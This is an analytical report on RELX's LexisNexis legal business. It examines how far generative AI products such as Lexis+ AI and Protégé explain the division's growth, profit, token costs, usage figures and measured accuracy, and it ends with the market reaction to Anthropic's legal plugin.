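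A similarly broad definition would have given LexisNexis a high figure before most customers had bought generative AI. Walsh said that analytics and decision tools made up around 60% of the legal business's portfolio in 2024, compared with about a quarter in the figures RELX gave investors in 2021. He said the company had built many of these tools with extractive AI, though some may not have used AI at all. But in July 2025, Engstrom said Lexis+ AI had reached about 20% of contract value. Depending on the definition, LexisNexis could have reported that AI products made up more than half of its business or a fifth of one product line.

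## How far AI explains the legal division's growth and profit

AI probably accounts for part of the Legal division's recent growth, but RELX has not published enough to show how much. Underlying revenue growth reached 10% in the first half of 2026, higher than in any full year since at least 2015. Growth had started to climb in 2021, about two years before LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI, and about one percentage point of the later rise came from a change in what RELX counts. A rough calculation from the company's figures suggests that upgrades to the AI platform could account for 1.5 to 4 of the 10 percentage points. Profit grew by 13%, but it had also grown at double-digit rates in the 2010s, when revenue was barely rising.

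### Why 10% growth became 6.6% in sterling

Underlying revenue growth is RELX's estimate of how fast its continuing businesses grew. According to Quartr's digest of the October 2026 update, the measure excludes currency movements, acquisitions, disposals, businesses held for sale, print, and the timing of trade shows that do not run every year. Inflation is not among the listed exclusions, so a price rise counts as growth just as a new customer does.

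In the first half of 2026, Legal grew 10% on this measure, Risk 8%, and the scientific and exhibitions businesses 6% each. But Legal's revenue in pounds rose 6.6%, from £900m to £959m.

Currency explains most of the £31m difference. North America provides 68% of Legal's revenue, according to RELX's August overview, *The global provider of information-based analytics and decision tools* (2026). The pound was stronger against the dollar than a year earlier, which reduced the value of that revenue in pounds. The same $1.3m subscription is worth £1m when a pound costs $1.30, but only about £963,000 when it costs $1.35.

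Businesses that RELX bought or sold account for the rest. Alliance News' *Relx eyes year of strong growth as half-year profit and sales climb* (2026) puts Legal's growth at 9% at constant currency, which excludes exchange-rate effects but includes acquisitions and disposals. On that basis, acquisitions and disposals subtracted about £9m and currency about £22m. Both percentages are rounded, so either amount could be off by several million pounds.

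It is therefore wrong to write that Legal's revenue rose 10% to £959m. The Global Legal Post's headline about a "10% H1 revenue jump" can lead readers to this mistake because it omits the word "underlying". Bowman (2026), in *ii view*, made the same error for the whole group, writing that adjusted sales were up 7% to £4.87bn. Revenue rose 2.7% to that total, and 7% was the underlying rate. InPublishing's *RELX publishes half-year results* (2026) avoided this by giving the two sterling totals and the underlying rate separately.

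The underlying rate is the better guide to demand because exchange rates don't reflect how much lawyers buy. It will also be the better guide if RELX completes its purchase of the French legal information company Doctrine, proposed in April 2026. Doctrine's sales would immediately increase Legal's reported revenue, even if existing LexisNexis customers spent no more.

### What Legal added to the group's 7%

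A division's contribution to group growth depends on its size as well as its growth rate. The table shows each division's growth rate multiplied by its share of revenue a year earlier. The shares exclude print and are estimates worked back from first-half 2026 revenue and the underlying growth rates.

| Division | Share of earlier revenue | Underlying growth | Contribution to group growth |
|---|---|---|---|
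| Risk | 38% | 8% | 3.1 points |
| Scientific, Technical & Medical | 29% | 6% | 1.8 points |
| Legal | 20% | 10% | 2.0 points |
| Exhibitions | 12% | 6% | 0.7 points |

The contributions add up to 7.6 points, although RELX reported 7%. Rounding can explain the difference, because Legal's 10%, for example, could be anywhere between 9.5% and 10.5%. Legal's contribution is close to two points at either end of that range.

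Legal therefore accounted for a little over a quarter of the group's growth and a fifth of its revenue. Risk grew more slowly but contributed more to the group's growth because it is nearly twice Legal's size. By the same calculation, the other three divisions together grew by about 7.0%, so Legal raised the group's growth rate by only about 0.6 percentage points.

The group's underlying growth rate was 7% in 2024, in 2025 and in the first nine months of 2026, although Koopman described the October 2026 update as showing "a jump in sales growth" as demand for AI products rose. The legal division's growth sped up over that period, but the division is too small to have changed the group's rounded figure by itself.

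### Growth before and after generative AI

The August overview shows that Legal's underlying revenue growth was 1% or 2% a year from 2015 until 2020, then rose every year.

| Period | Revenue growth | Adjusted operating profit growth | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2% | 8% | |
| 2020 | 1% | 7% | Lexis+ launched in September |
| 2021 | 3% | 5% | |
| 2022 | 5% | 8% | |
| 2023 | 6% | 8% | Lexis+ AI launched |
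| 2024 | 7% | 9% | Protégé previewed |
| 2025 | 9% | 12% | Protégé launched in full; print left out |
| First half of 2026 | 10% | 13% | |

Growth rose by four points between 2019 and 2023. Generative AI can explain very little of this, because LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI only in 2023 and new sales take years to show up fully in revenue. Lexis+ is a more likely cause, because customers were moving to it during these years and typically paid more when they did. High inflation in 2022 and 2023 may also have let LexisNexis raise prices more than usual.

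Legal's underlying growth rate then rose by another four points between 2023 and the first half of 2026, but one of those points came from excluding print. RELX included print in the calculation until 2025, then began to report it separately on the grounds that the long move to electronic publishing was over. Print had fallen from 64% of group revenue to 4% in 25 years.

Leaving a shrinking product out of the calculation raises the reported growth rate, even if customers buy nothing extra. Suppose electronic products bring in £95 of every £100 and grow 9%, while print brings in £5 and falls 7%. Total revenue would grow by about 8.2%, but RELX would report 9% if it left print out.

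In July 2025, Deutsche Bank analyst Steve Liechti asked what the growth rates would have been on the old basis, with print included. Luff replied that Legal would have grown 8%, not 9%, according to RELX's transcript. The division had grown 7% in 2024 on that basis, so only half of the apparent two-point jump was a real improvement.

Two months later, Walsh told J.P. Morgan that growth had gone "from three to five to six to seven to nine per cent", without mentioning that the last figure was calculated on a different basis. The August overview does note under its charts that figures for 2024 and earlier include print.

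Excluding the print effect, the division's growth rate has risen by about three percentage points since 2023, compared with four in the previous four years. Judging by timing alone, growth was already accelerating when generative AI arrived.

However, this comparison could understate AI's contribution, because it assumes that growth would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 level. Lexis+ had reached about 80% of contract value after four years, so by late 2024 few customers were left to upgrade. Growth might have fallen back towards 5% or lower if LexisNexis had had no new product to sell. In that case, AI would have prevented a slowdown as well as producing the increase. Nobody outside the company can test this properly, but it is the best argument for attributing a large share of the 10% to AI.

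### What upgrades could add to revenue

RELX usually attributes Legal's growth to a shift towards analytics and decision tools, which grow faster than reference products. But faster growth alone cannot explain the rise in these tools' share of the portfolio from about a quarter in the 2021 figures to around 60% in 2024. If the tools had grown 10% a year and everything else 2%, their share would still have been below 30% after three years.

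Most of the shift probably came from customers moving to Lexis+, which combines reference material and analytics in one subscription. If RELX counts the whole subscription as analytics, an upgrade moves all of that customer's spending into the faster-growing category. But the division's revenue rises only by the extra amount the customer pays, which RELX calls the spend uplift.

In the conversation RELX published, Walsh described double-digit uplifts, which can compound as a firm moves to Lexis+, then to Lexis+ AI, then to a version of Protégé connected to its own documents. If each step added exactly 10%, a firm that started at £100,000 a year would end up paying £133,100. The first step involved no generative AI, so AI would account for £23,100 of the £33,100 increase.

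Walsh gave no averages, and "double digit" could mean 10% or 30%. The uplift also comes once, while growth is measured annually, so a 10% increase at the end of a three-year contract works out at a little over 3% a year. That may not be much more than an ordinary price rise. RELX has not said whether the uplift includes ordinary price rises or comes on top of them. If it includes them, customers would have paid part of the uplift even without AI.

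A rough estimate of what the second step adds starts with subscriptions, which provide 84% of Legal's revenue. If a third of them come up for renewal each year, renewals account for 28% of revenue. Three quarters of that now goes to the AI platform, so upgrades would affect about 21% of the division's revenue in a year. The second column of results applies the same shares only to law firms and corporate legal departments, in case Engstrom's renewal figure did not cover other customers.

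| Average uplift | Added to growth if the shares apply to the whole division | Added if they apply only to law firms and corporate legal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 15% | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 20% | 4.2 points | 2.9 points |

These estimates are probably somewhat high for the platform upgrade alone. They count every renewal on the AI platform as a first upgrade, and they apply the three-quarters share to the full year, although the share was lower in 2025. But they leave out purchases of extras and new customers who came to LexisNexis because of its AI. They would also be higher if the average uplift were above 20%.

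At least half of the 10% must then come from somewhere else, unless uplifts are much larger than Walsh implied. The most likely sources are ordinary price rises, new customers and late moves from Lexis Advance to Lexis+. AI may contribute to some of these. It may also prevent losses that would reduce growth, for example if a firm that would have left for Westlaw stays because it likes Protégé.

### Evidence from customers and competitors

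The legal division grew fastest in the markets where its AI platform sells best. Its business with law firms and corporate legal departments grew at a double-digit rate in the first half of 2026. In his prepared remarks on the July call, according to RELX's transcript, Engstrom attributed this growth to the continued adoption of Lexis+ with Protégé.

RELX did not give the exact growth rate for these customers. If they grew 11%, the other 30% of the division must have grown by nearly 8% to produce a total of 10%, which would suggest that much of the growth has little to do with lawyers buying AI. If they grew 12%, the rest grew by about 5%, which would fit an AI explanation better. But Engstrom had already described the other segments as typically slower-growing, so even a wide gap between the two groups could be older than the AI platform.

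Demand for legal work may have helped too. On the July 2025 call, Henry Hayden, an analyst at Rothschild & Co Redburn, said that demand in the legal industry appeared to have been strong through the first half of that year. Engstrom said this was probably accurate, but that the value of the new tools was "so much more important" for LexisNexis than changes in the industry's growth. He gave no figures for the comparison.

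Thomson Reuters' legal segment grew 9% in the third quarter of 2026, almost as fast as LexisNexis's 10%. Both companies sell AI products to the same busy law firms, so their similar growth could come from the AI products or from how busy the firms are. The similarity makes it less likely that LexisNexis's growth reflects something unique to Protégé.

### Separating AI from price and new customers

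RELX could settle much of this by publishing a breakdown of the 10% growth. It would start with the previous year's revenue and separately add the gains from price rises on unchanged products, upgrades to the AI platform, extras and new customers. It would then subtract what the division lost through cancellations and customers moving to cheaper products.

Even with this breakdown, we would not know what the upgrading customers would have paid without AI. Suppose one firm moves to Lexis+ with Protégé and pays 15% more, while a similar firm renews Lexis+ and pays 5% more. The best estimate of the AI effect is then the difference, 10 percentage points. LexisNexis could make this comparison across thousands of renewals, grouped by size and type of firm. The result could still overstate AI's effect, because fast-growing firms may be both keener on AI and readier to spend more on everything.

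LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in the United States first and, according to Walsh, finished introducing it worldwide within about twelve months. If growth in each country rose soon after the product arrived, and not before, that would be good evidence that AI contributed. Twelve months is short compared with a three-year contract, so new contracts would show the effect more clearly than revenue. RELX publishes Legal's revenue by region, but not its growth by country or the value of new contracts.

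For now, RELX's forecasts help little in judging how far AI explains Legal's growth. The company expects "strong" growth from the division for the whole of 2026, but Luff said in July that it uses the word for any rate of 6% or above. Growth could therefore fall by four points and still match the forecast.

### Profit

Adjusted operating profit, RELX's preferred measure of a division's earnings before interest and tax, excludes some accounting charges, such as the gradual write-down of brands and software from acquired companies. Legal's adjusted operating profit was £208m in the first half of 2026, about 22% of its revenue. It grew 13% on the underlying measure and 12% at constant currency including acquisitions and disposals.

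Legal needed only a small efficiency gain to grow profit by 13% while revenue grew by 10%. Its costs take up nearly four fifths of revenue, so a small difference between cost growth and revenue growth has a large effect on profit. The published rates imply that costs grew by about 9%. If costs had grown by 10%, profit for the half year would have been roughly £202m or £203m, only £5m or £6m lower than it was.

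Luff gave AI some credit for this gap. He told analysts in July that RELX was using generative AI internally and that the difference between cost and revenue growth had become "a little bit bigger". In September 2025, Walsh said that about 30% of Legal's new code came from generative AI tools and that productivity in software development had risen by roughly 20% to 30%. LexisNexis also uses AI in its editorial work, and people review the results.

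These savings would increase profit even if no customer bought an AI product. They may not show up as lower costs, because if developers work 25% faster, LexisNexis can either employ fewer of them or release more software with the same number. According to the August overview, the division has more than doubled how often it releases software since it adopted generative AI tools, which suggests that it has taken much of the benefit as extra output.

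The longer record makes it harder to attribute the 13% profit growth to AI. Legal's underlying profit grew 12% in 2016, 11% in 2017 and 10% in 2018, while revenue grew only 2% in each of those years. LexisNexis could therefore increase profit by double digits through cost control well before generative AI. Recent profit growth, by contrast, comes mostly from rising revenue, which a company can sustain for longer than cost cuts.

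Current profit may also not reflect the full cost of developing AI. RELX's capital expenditure, its spending on assets that last for several years, rose from £255m to £292m across the group in the first half of 2026. If some of this paid for AI software, RELX will deduct most of that cost from future profits. RELX has not said how much of the increase was for AI or for Legal.

### Fixed subscriptions and the cost of tokens

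AI products have a running cost that a conventional legal database mostly lacks. Each time a lawyer asks Protégé a question, LexisNexis pays for the tokens used. Longer documents and tasks with more steps use more tokens, but the customer's subscription price stays the same.

A vendor that charges by the token passes the risk of heavy use to its customers. The $500,000 bill in Fitzpatrick's example was two thirds higher than the customer had expected. Under a fixed subscription, the customer would have paid the agreed price and the vendor would have absorbed the additional model costs. Fitzpatrick was describing an unnamed customer of a competitor, so the example is best treated as an illustration of the risk, not as evidence of how often it happens.

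Predictable bills probably help LexisNexis sell its platform. Lawyers often have to agree a budget in advance, and a fixed price lets them experiment without worrying about the cost of each question. But a fixed price also gives them no financial reason to limit their use.

Adam Berlin of Goldman Sachs raised this problem on the July 2026 call, asking whether RELX would eventually need to charge by consumption. Luff replied that token costs were rising but were "still less than 1% of our overall cost base". Berlin's questions were about Legal, but "our overall cost base" most naturally means RELX as a whole.

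The distinction matters because RELX is much larger than its legal business. The group had revenue of £4,871m and adjusted operating profit of £1,727m in the first half of 2026, according to RELX's results summary, so its costs were about £3.1bn. One per cent of that is roughly £31m. Legal's costs were about £751m. If Legal used every token RELX paid for, tokens could therefore make up as much as 4% of the division's costs and still fit Luff's statement.

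The true share is almost certainly lower, because RELX's scientific business also sells AI tools and its developers use AI to write code. If Legal accounted for half of the group's token costs, its token costs would be at most about £16m, or 2% of the division's costs. Luff's answer suggests that tokens are not a serious burden at present. But £31m would equal 15% of Legal's adjusted operating profit for the half year, so the cost could become important if it grew several times over.

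### Heavier use under three-year prices

Walsh said in September 2025 that LexisNexis's average cost per transaction with a large language model had fallen by about 24% in twelve months. He expected it to keep falling and called the additional cost of generative AI "not really material at all".

Total costs can still rise if customers use the models more. When the cost of each transaction falls by 24%, a rise in use of about 32% cancels out the saving. Walsh said in the same conversation that the number of active Lexis+ AI users had grown 92% in a year. If each user had made as many transactions as before, total costs would have risen by about 46%. This fits Luff's later remark that token costs were going up.

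Agentic tasks could make use grow much faster than the number of users. A simple question might need only a few calls to a model, while a request to research a dispute, compare several contracts and draft a letter could need dozens. RELX is encouraging this kind of work. The August overview lists hundreds of prebuilt workflows as releases in progress, and agents for thousands of roles and tasks as the next stage.

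On the July call, Engstrom said that the number of users was growing faster than the number of institutions, and usage faster still, which he called a very positive trend. This is a good sign for renewals, since customers who rely on a product are less likely to leave. But under an enterprise subscription, extra users and questions raise LexisNexis's costs immediately, while extra revenue may not come until the next contract.

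The table shows a hypothetical three-year contract worth £100,000 a year. Models cost £3,000 in the first year and other costs are £75,000 every year, so the first-year profit is £22,000. The starting model cost is deliberately high, close to the maximum for Legal consistent with Luff's statement. The cost of each transaction falls by 24% a year.

| Growth in use each year | Model cost in year 2 | Model cost in year 3 | Profit in year 3 |
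|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | £3,000 | £3,000 | £22,000 |
| Use doubles | £4,600 | £6,900 | £18,100 |
| Use triples | £6,800 | £15,600 | £9,400 |

If use triples every year, the contract loses more than half its profit by the third year, even though each transaction has become much cheaper. With a starting cost of £1,000, the same growth would bring the model cost to £5,200 in year three, which LexisNexis could absorb much more easily. The outcome depends heavily on the current token cost in Legal and how quickly it is growing, and RELX has published neither figure.

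LexisNexis can limit the damage in several ways. It can send simple steps to cheaper models, and according to the August overview it now uses 17 models, up from the 14 Walsh mentioned a year earlier. Luff called the company's ability to manage token use "a significant competitive advantage", but he did not compare its costs with competitors' costs. LexisNexis can also sell the most demanding tools as extras, so that the heaviest users pay more before their main contract ends.

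Contracts also expire at different times. If renewals are spread evenly, the average contract has about a year and a half left to run, and LexisNexis can set new prices for a third of its subscriptions each year. It should therefore be able to manage a gradual rise in token costs. But if costs rose suddenly, perhaps because many firms handed routine work to agents in the same year, about two thirds of its subscriptions would still be on older prices twelve months later.

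## Whether lawyers who buy the tools use them and get correct answers

Use of LexisNexis's AI platform is growing, but RELX has not said what share of the lawyers with access use it. Surveys suggest that most lawyers now use some kind of AI, often a general chatbot, but the surveys all come from companies that sell AI tools to lawyers. Independent evidence on accuracy is scarce. In the most recent test of a LexisNexis tool, published in March 2026, the tool missed about 70% of the state laws it should have found, although the task was unusually hard.

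### What RELX reports about use

Engstrom's 90% figure measures purchases, so it doesn't show how much lawyers use the tools or whether they benefit. Suppose a law firm with 200 lawyers buys an enterprise subscription to Lexis+ with Protégé. LexisNexis would presumably count all 200 as entitled users because they have access. Perhaps 120 open the assistant in a given month, and 40 use it every day. The firm gains only if these lawyers work faster or better, after allowing for the time they spend checking the results.

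RELX has described access and use mostly through growth rates.

| Date | What RELX reported | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Entitled users of Lexis+ AI up 91% in 12 months, active users up 92% | The number of each, and what "active" means |
| February 2026 | Customers with enterprise subscriptions more than doubled in a year, with usage growing faster | The starting number and the growth rate of usage |
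| July 2026 | Users growing faster than institutions, and usage faster than users | All three growth rates |

The September 2025 figures Walsh gave in the conversation RELX published show that the share of entitled users who were active barely changed over the year. If 50% were active at the start, about 50.3% were active at the end. If 10% were active at the start, the share was still about 10%. Active use therefore grew almost entirely because more people had access.

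Walsh also said that Lexis+ AI had tens of thousands of customers and hundreds of thousands of users, who carried out hundreds of thousands of "workflow activities" a month. If there were 300,000 users and 300,000 activities a month, the average user would carry out one a month. But these activities probably exclude ordinary research questions, so total use would be higher.

On the February 2026 call, Luff said Lexis+ AI had "multiple hundreds of thousands" of users, according to RELX's transcript. Walsh had said that LexisNexis had 4.5 million users in all. If Luff's phrase means 200,000 to 900,000 users, that is 4% to 20% of the total. The share among practising lawyers is probably higher, since the total is likely to include students and people who only read the news service.

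In July 2026 Will Packer, an analyst at BNP Paribas, asked for engagement or revenue figures comparable with those of newer legal AI companies. Engstrom replied that LexisNexis had "many hundreds of thousands" of users and "very high usage", according to RELX's transcript, but gave no exact numbers. The most useful missing figure is the share of users with access who open the assistant in a typical week. A low share would suggest that many firms are paying for something their lawyers ignore, which could become a problem at renewal.

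### How many lawyers use AI at all

In October and November 2025 Thomson Reuters surveyed 1,514 people working in law, tax, corporate risk and government across 27 countries for its *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026). Forty per cent said their organisation was already using generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier. The figure was 41% for law firms and 47% for corporate legal departments. Respondents could answer that their organisation was already using it, planning to, considering it or had no plans, so a firm running one small trial would count the same as a firm where everyone used AI daily.

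The sample probably overstates adoption, because Thomson Reuters took names from its own lists and kept only people familiar with AI. The rise from 22% to 40% is more reliable than either figure alone, provided the company recruited people the same way both years.

Among all respondents, 57% used public tools such as ChatGPT for work, and 31% used paid AI tools made for their industry, up 14 percentage points in a year. Of those who used generative AI, 82% used it at least weekly. In the previous survey, 29% had predicted that it would become central to their work within a year, but the share who said it was central rose by only three points.

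LexisNexis's own surveys show higher figures. *Scaling up*, based on a mid-2026 survey of 543 British legal professionals, reports that 94% used AI, 74% at least weekly and 34% daily. Only 29% said AI was embedded in their organisation's strategy and operations, while 43% said they were experimenting but making slow progress. An earlier release, *Two-thirds of UK Lawyers Now Use AI, Yet Firm Culture Slows Progress*, put adoption at 46% in January 2025 and 61% in a later survey. Part of the jump to 94% may come from a change in wording, because the earlier figures were for generative AI and the latest appears to count any AI tool.

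Clio, which sells software for running law firms, surveyed more than 500 legal professionals in the UK and Ireland for its 2026 report and found that 89% used AI in some capacity, the Law Gazette reported.

The 40% and 94% figures can both be right because Thomson Reuters asked about organisations in many countries in late 2025, while LexisNexis asked about individuals in one country about six months later. A lawyer who uses ChatGPT without the firm's knowledge would count only in the LexisNexis survey. Unapproved use seems to be common. In another Thomson Reuters survey, 34% of professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026).

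The sponsors of all three surveys benefit if lawyers believe that their competitors have already adopted AI. The surveys are good evidence that use is spreading, but they do not show how many lawyers use Lexis+ with Protégé.

### What users gain

For *The mentorship gap*, LexisNexis surveyed 873 legal professionals in the UK and Ireland in December 2025 and January 2026 about the effects of AI. Among users of paid legal platforms such as Lexis+ AI, 65% said they produced work faster and 31% said its quality was higher. Among users of AI tools of any kind, the figures were 58% and 29%.

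Lawyers on paid platforms were only two percentage points more likely than AI users in general to say their work was better, a surprisingly small difference given that LexisNexis sells its platform on the quality of its content. The gap with people who used only general chatbots would be somewhat wider, because the figures for all AI users include those on paid platforms. The lawyers were also judging their own work, and some may have thought about how quickly they got a first draft and forgotten how long they spent correcting it. One in-house legal leader told LexisNexis in the mid-2026 survey that reviewing AI output could take as long as writing the document.

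In September 2025, Walsh made a much larger claim, that large law firms could add tens of millions of dollars in revenue and profit by using LexisNexis's AI tools effectively. He cited a study by the research company Forrester as third-party evidence, but LexisNexis commissioned the study, as it acknowledges on its product page, *Lexis+ AI Legal Research Platform & AI Assistant*. The page advertises a return on investment of 344% over three years for large law firms, or an estimated £4.44 in benefits for every £1 of cost.

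The study is part of Forrester's Total Economic Impact series, for which it typically interviews a small number of existing customers, combines their answers into an imaginary "composite" organisation and models its costs and benefits. The method does not compare firms that bought the product with similar firms that did not. Customers who agree to an interview may also be more satisfied than average.

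Such an estimate depends heavily on what lawyers do with the time they save. Suppose AI saves a lawyer 100 hours a year, and the firm charges £300 an hour. The firm gains £30,000 in revenue if it fills all those hours with other paid work, but only £7,500 if it fills a quarter of them. If it bills by the hour and has no other work, its revenue falls. Few firms could check Forrester's estimate against their own results, since only 18% of the professionals in Thomson Reuters' survey said their organisation measured the return on AI.

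### How an answer can cite a real case and still be wrong

Walsh said hallucination was "basically not an issue," partly because of automatic citation checks. These checks can confirm that a case exists but not that it supports the answer.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a study of American court filings, divides citation errors into five types. In some filings the cited case did not exist, or its name and reference belonged to different cases. In others the case was real, but the filing gave the wrong page, misquoted the judge or misstated what the court had decided. Someone usually has to read the case to find a misstated decision.

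Magesh, Surani and colleagues' *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study by researchers at Stanford and Yale, describes several errors of this kind in Lexis+ AI. The legal research site LLRX reproduces the examples in *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, the tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge had decided. It also described a rule from a case called *Arturo D.* as good law, while citing the later case that had overruled it. The later case was genuine, so a link check would have found nothing wrong. Shepard's would probably have missed the error too if it checked only the later case, because the earlier case was the one that had been overruled.

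*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) quotes a public defender who described the same problem. The lawyer said that the Westlaw and LexisNexis assistants produced reasonable-sounding text but "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" claimed. In the lawyer's example, an assistant explained whether Missouri courts recognise temporary insanity and cited a case that did not support the explanation. This is one person's experience, but it shows how a lawyer who checks only that a case exists can still be misled.

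*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes testing whether the cited authority supports each important claim, in the right jurisdiction and at the right date. According to LLRX, LexisNexis promised in 2024 "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". That standard is narrower, because an answer could meet it and still get the law wrong.

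AI can also help find these errors, but it raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. The best system, built on GPT-5, caught 84% of the errors, but its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55%. Those two figures imply that roughly six in ten of its warnings were mistaken. The researchers did not test Shepard's Verify, the checking tool LexisNexis announced in October 2026.

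### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues ran what is still the best-known test of commercial legal research tools. They wrote more than 200 questions and registered their method in advance, which made it harder to adjust the test to suit the results. They compared Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' tools with GPT-4, a general-purpose model. Reviewers marked each answer as correct, incomplete or hallucinated. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, even if every case it cited was real.

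Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers correct. It hallucinated on more than one question in six, and a little under a fifth of its answers were incomplete. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was correct 42% of the time and hallucinated on a third of the questions. All the specialist tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. A second check agreed with the original labels on 85% of answers, so the marking involved some judgment.

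The first version of the study compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product with a narrower purpose, and left out the company's Westlaw tool. Critics called this an apples-to-oranges comparison, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), and the researchers later tested the Westlaw tool as well.

In a release dated 1 June 2024, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), LexisNexis said its product gave accurate answers at "more than three times" the rate of the Thomson Reuters product, meaning Ask Practical Law AI. The comparison with the Westlaw tool was less flattering, at about one and a half times the rate.

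Both companies disputed the findings, and Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed fewer hallucinations. A peer-reviewed version, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), still reported hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. The researchers had finished testing in April 2024, and by publication LexisNexis had released a second generation of Lexis+ AI, followed by Protégé. The study shows that retrieval from a good legal database did not prevent errors in 2024, but its percentages do not measure the current platform's accuracy.

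### Newer tests

LexisNexis has stayed out of the main published comparisons since then. In February 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published its first report on legal tools. Vals AI had initially evaluated Lexis+ AI, but LexisNexis withdrew the product from the tasks in the report.

In a later test of legal research, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with lawyers who worked without generative AI. Each answered 200 questions about American law, and reviewers marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, while the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT and the specialist tools both averaged 80%, but the specialist tools scored six points higher for the quality of their sources.

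LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part in Vals AI's legal research benchmark and gave no reason, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results published. That vendor does not appear to be LexisNexis, since LawNext named vLex as a company that had agreed to take part and later withdrew. Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before publication, so the published scores may make the industry look better than it is.

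The March 2026 test, reported in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), did include a LexisNexis feature that compares the laws of all 50 American states. LexisNexis had advertised it as doing in minutes what used to take weeks. The test consisted of 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while starting a business. The researchers took the correct answers from tables compiled by lawyers at the US Department of Labor.

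Lexis+ AI, using Protégé, answered 64% of the questions correctly. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly, and answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. When Lexis+ AI reported that a state had a particular law, it was right 69% of the time, but it found only 29% of the laws listed in the tables.

On a sample of 24 questions, the tool's accuracy rose from 66% to 83% when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50, and half of its answers changed. The sample is small, but a lawyer would reasonably expect the same answer about Nevada regardless of how many other states were in the request.

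Some of the researchers who ran this test had a conflict of interest, because they had helped build STARA, a rival tool that came first with 83%. The researchers also found that the government's lawyers had missed 135 laws that STARA had identified. Correcting the answers raised STARA's score to 92%, but the researchers did not fully recheck the commercial tools, so comparing STARA's 92% with LexisNexis's 64% would be unfair. A full correction might not help LexisNexis, because its tool would gain points for any missing laws it had found but lose points wherever it had agreed with the government's mistakes.

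The score is also a poor guide to performance on simpler questions. In Vals AI's test, participants scored 14 points lower on average on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. The researchers tested one feature of the platform, and LexisNexis may have improved it since.

There is no good independent figure for how often Lexis+ with Protégé answers ordinary legal questions correctly. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a research review, notes that tests of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that the studies measure different tasks. Vendors also test their own products. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters assessed its assistant, CoCounsel, on a benchmark the company had designed. Walsh said that customers gave LexisNexis the highest marks in the market for answer quality, but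 the company ran those tests and he gave no scores.

### False citations in court

By October 2026, one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Afane and colleagues wrote earlier, when the worldwide total was a little over 400, that the reported cases came largely from consumer chatbots, not legal research platforms.

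Liu and colleagues asked eight versions of ChatGPT to draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About a quarter of the citations from the GPT-3.5 versions were false. The rate fell to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1, the newest version they tested, from late 2025. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or had the wrong name, so the true error rates were probably higher.

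The court totals cannot show how much safer the specialist products are. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with each tool, and judges do not catch every error.

Specialist legal tools have also led to errors in court filings. In *United States v. Farris*, decided on 3 April 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's office had prepared with CoCounsel. LLRX reports that the brief cited real authorities, but the court held that this did not excuse the lawyer, who had left staff to supervise the AI's work. In October 2026 another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Both cases involved Thomson Reuters products, but Magesh and colleagues had earlier found that Lexis+ AI also cited real cases for claims they did not support.

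British lawyers seem to have become more worried about AI's accuracy as they have used it more. In LexisNexis's surveys, the share concerned about inaccurate output rose from 57% at the start of 2024 to 83% in mid-2026. In its survey of 873 legal professionals, 69% also feared that new lawyers lacked the skills to check sources. Firms that buy the platform therefore still need people who can read the cases behind an answer, which takes up some of the time the AI saves.

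## Whether the figure answers the fear that AI will displace LexisNexis

The 90% figure shows that LexisNexis's new business is now almost all on its AI platform. It doesn't show whether AI companies are taking business away, because a publisher losing customers could report the same percentage. The legal division's 10% growth over the first nine months of 2026 is better evidence, and it makes a sudden loss of customers very unlikely. A slow loss would barely show yet, because most customers are on three-year contracts.

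### Anthropic's legal plugin and the fall in RELX's shares

On 2 February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a plugin for legal work (Kozaris, Campbell and Kumaragamage, 2026, *AI and the legal profession*). Anthropic described it on its website as a productivity plugin for in-house legal teams (Maatouk, 2026, *Relx, Pearson and Informa slide as Anthropic launches AI legal tool*). It was mainly for Cowork, a desktop application in which Claude carries out tasks, though some reports called it a plugin for the Claude chatbot. It also worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

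Anthropic said the plugin could review contracts, sort non-disclosure agreements, and write briefings and templated replies, according to MoneyAM's *Late market roundup*. The list did not include searching case law. The company also warned that licensed attorneys should review the output before relying on it, DIGIT reported.

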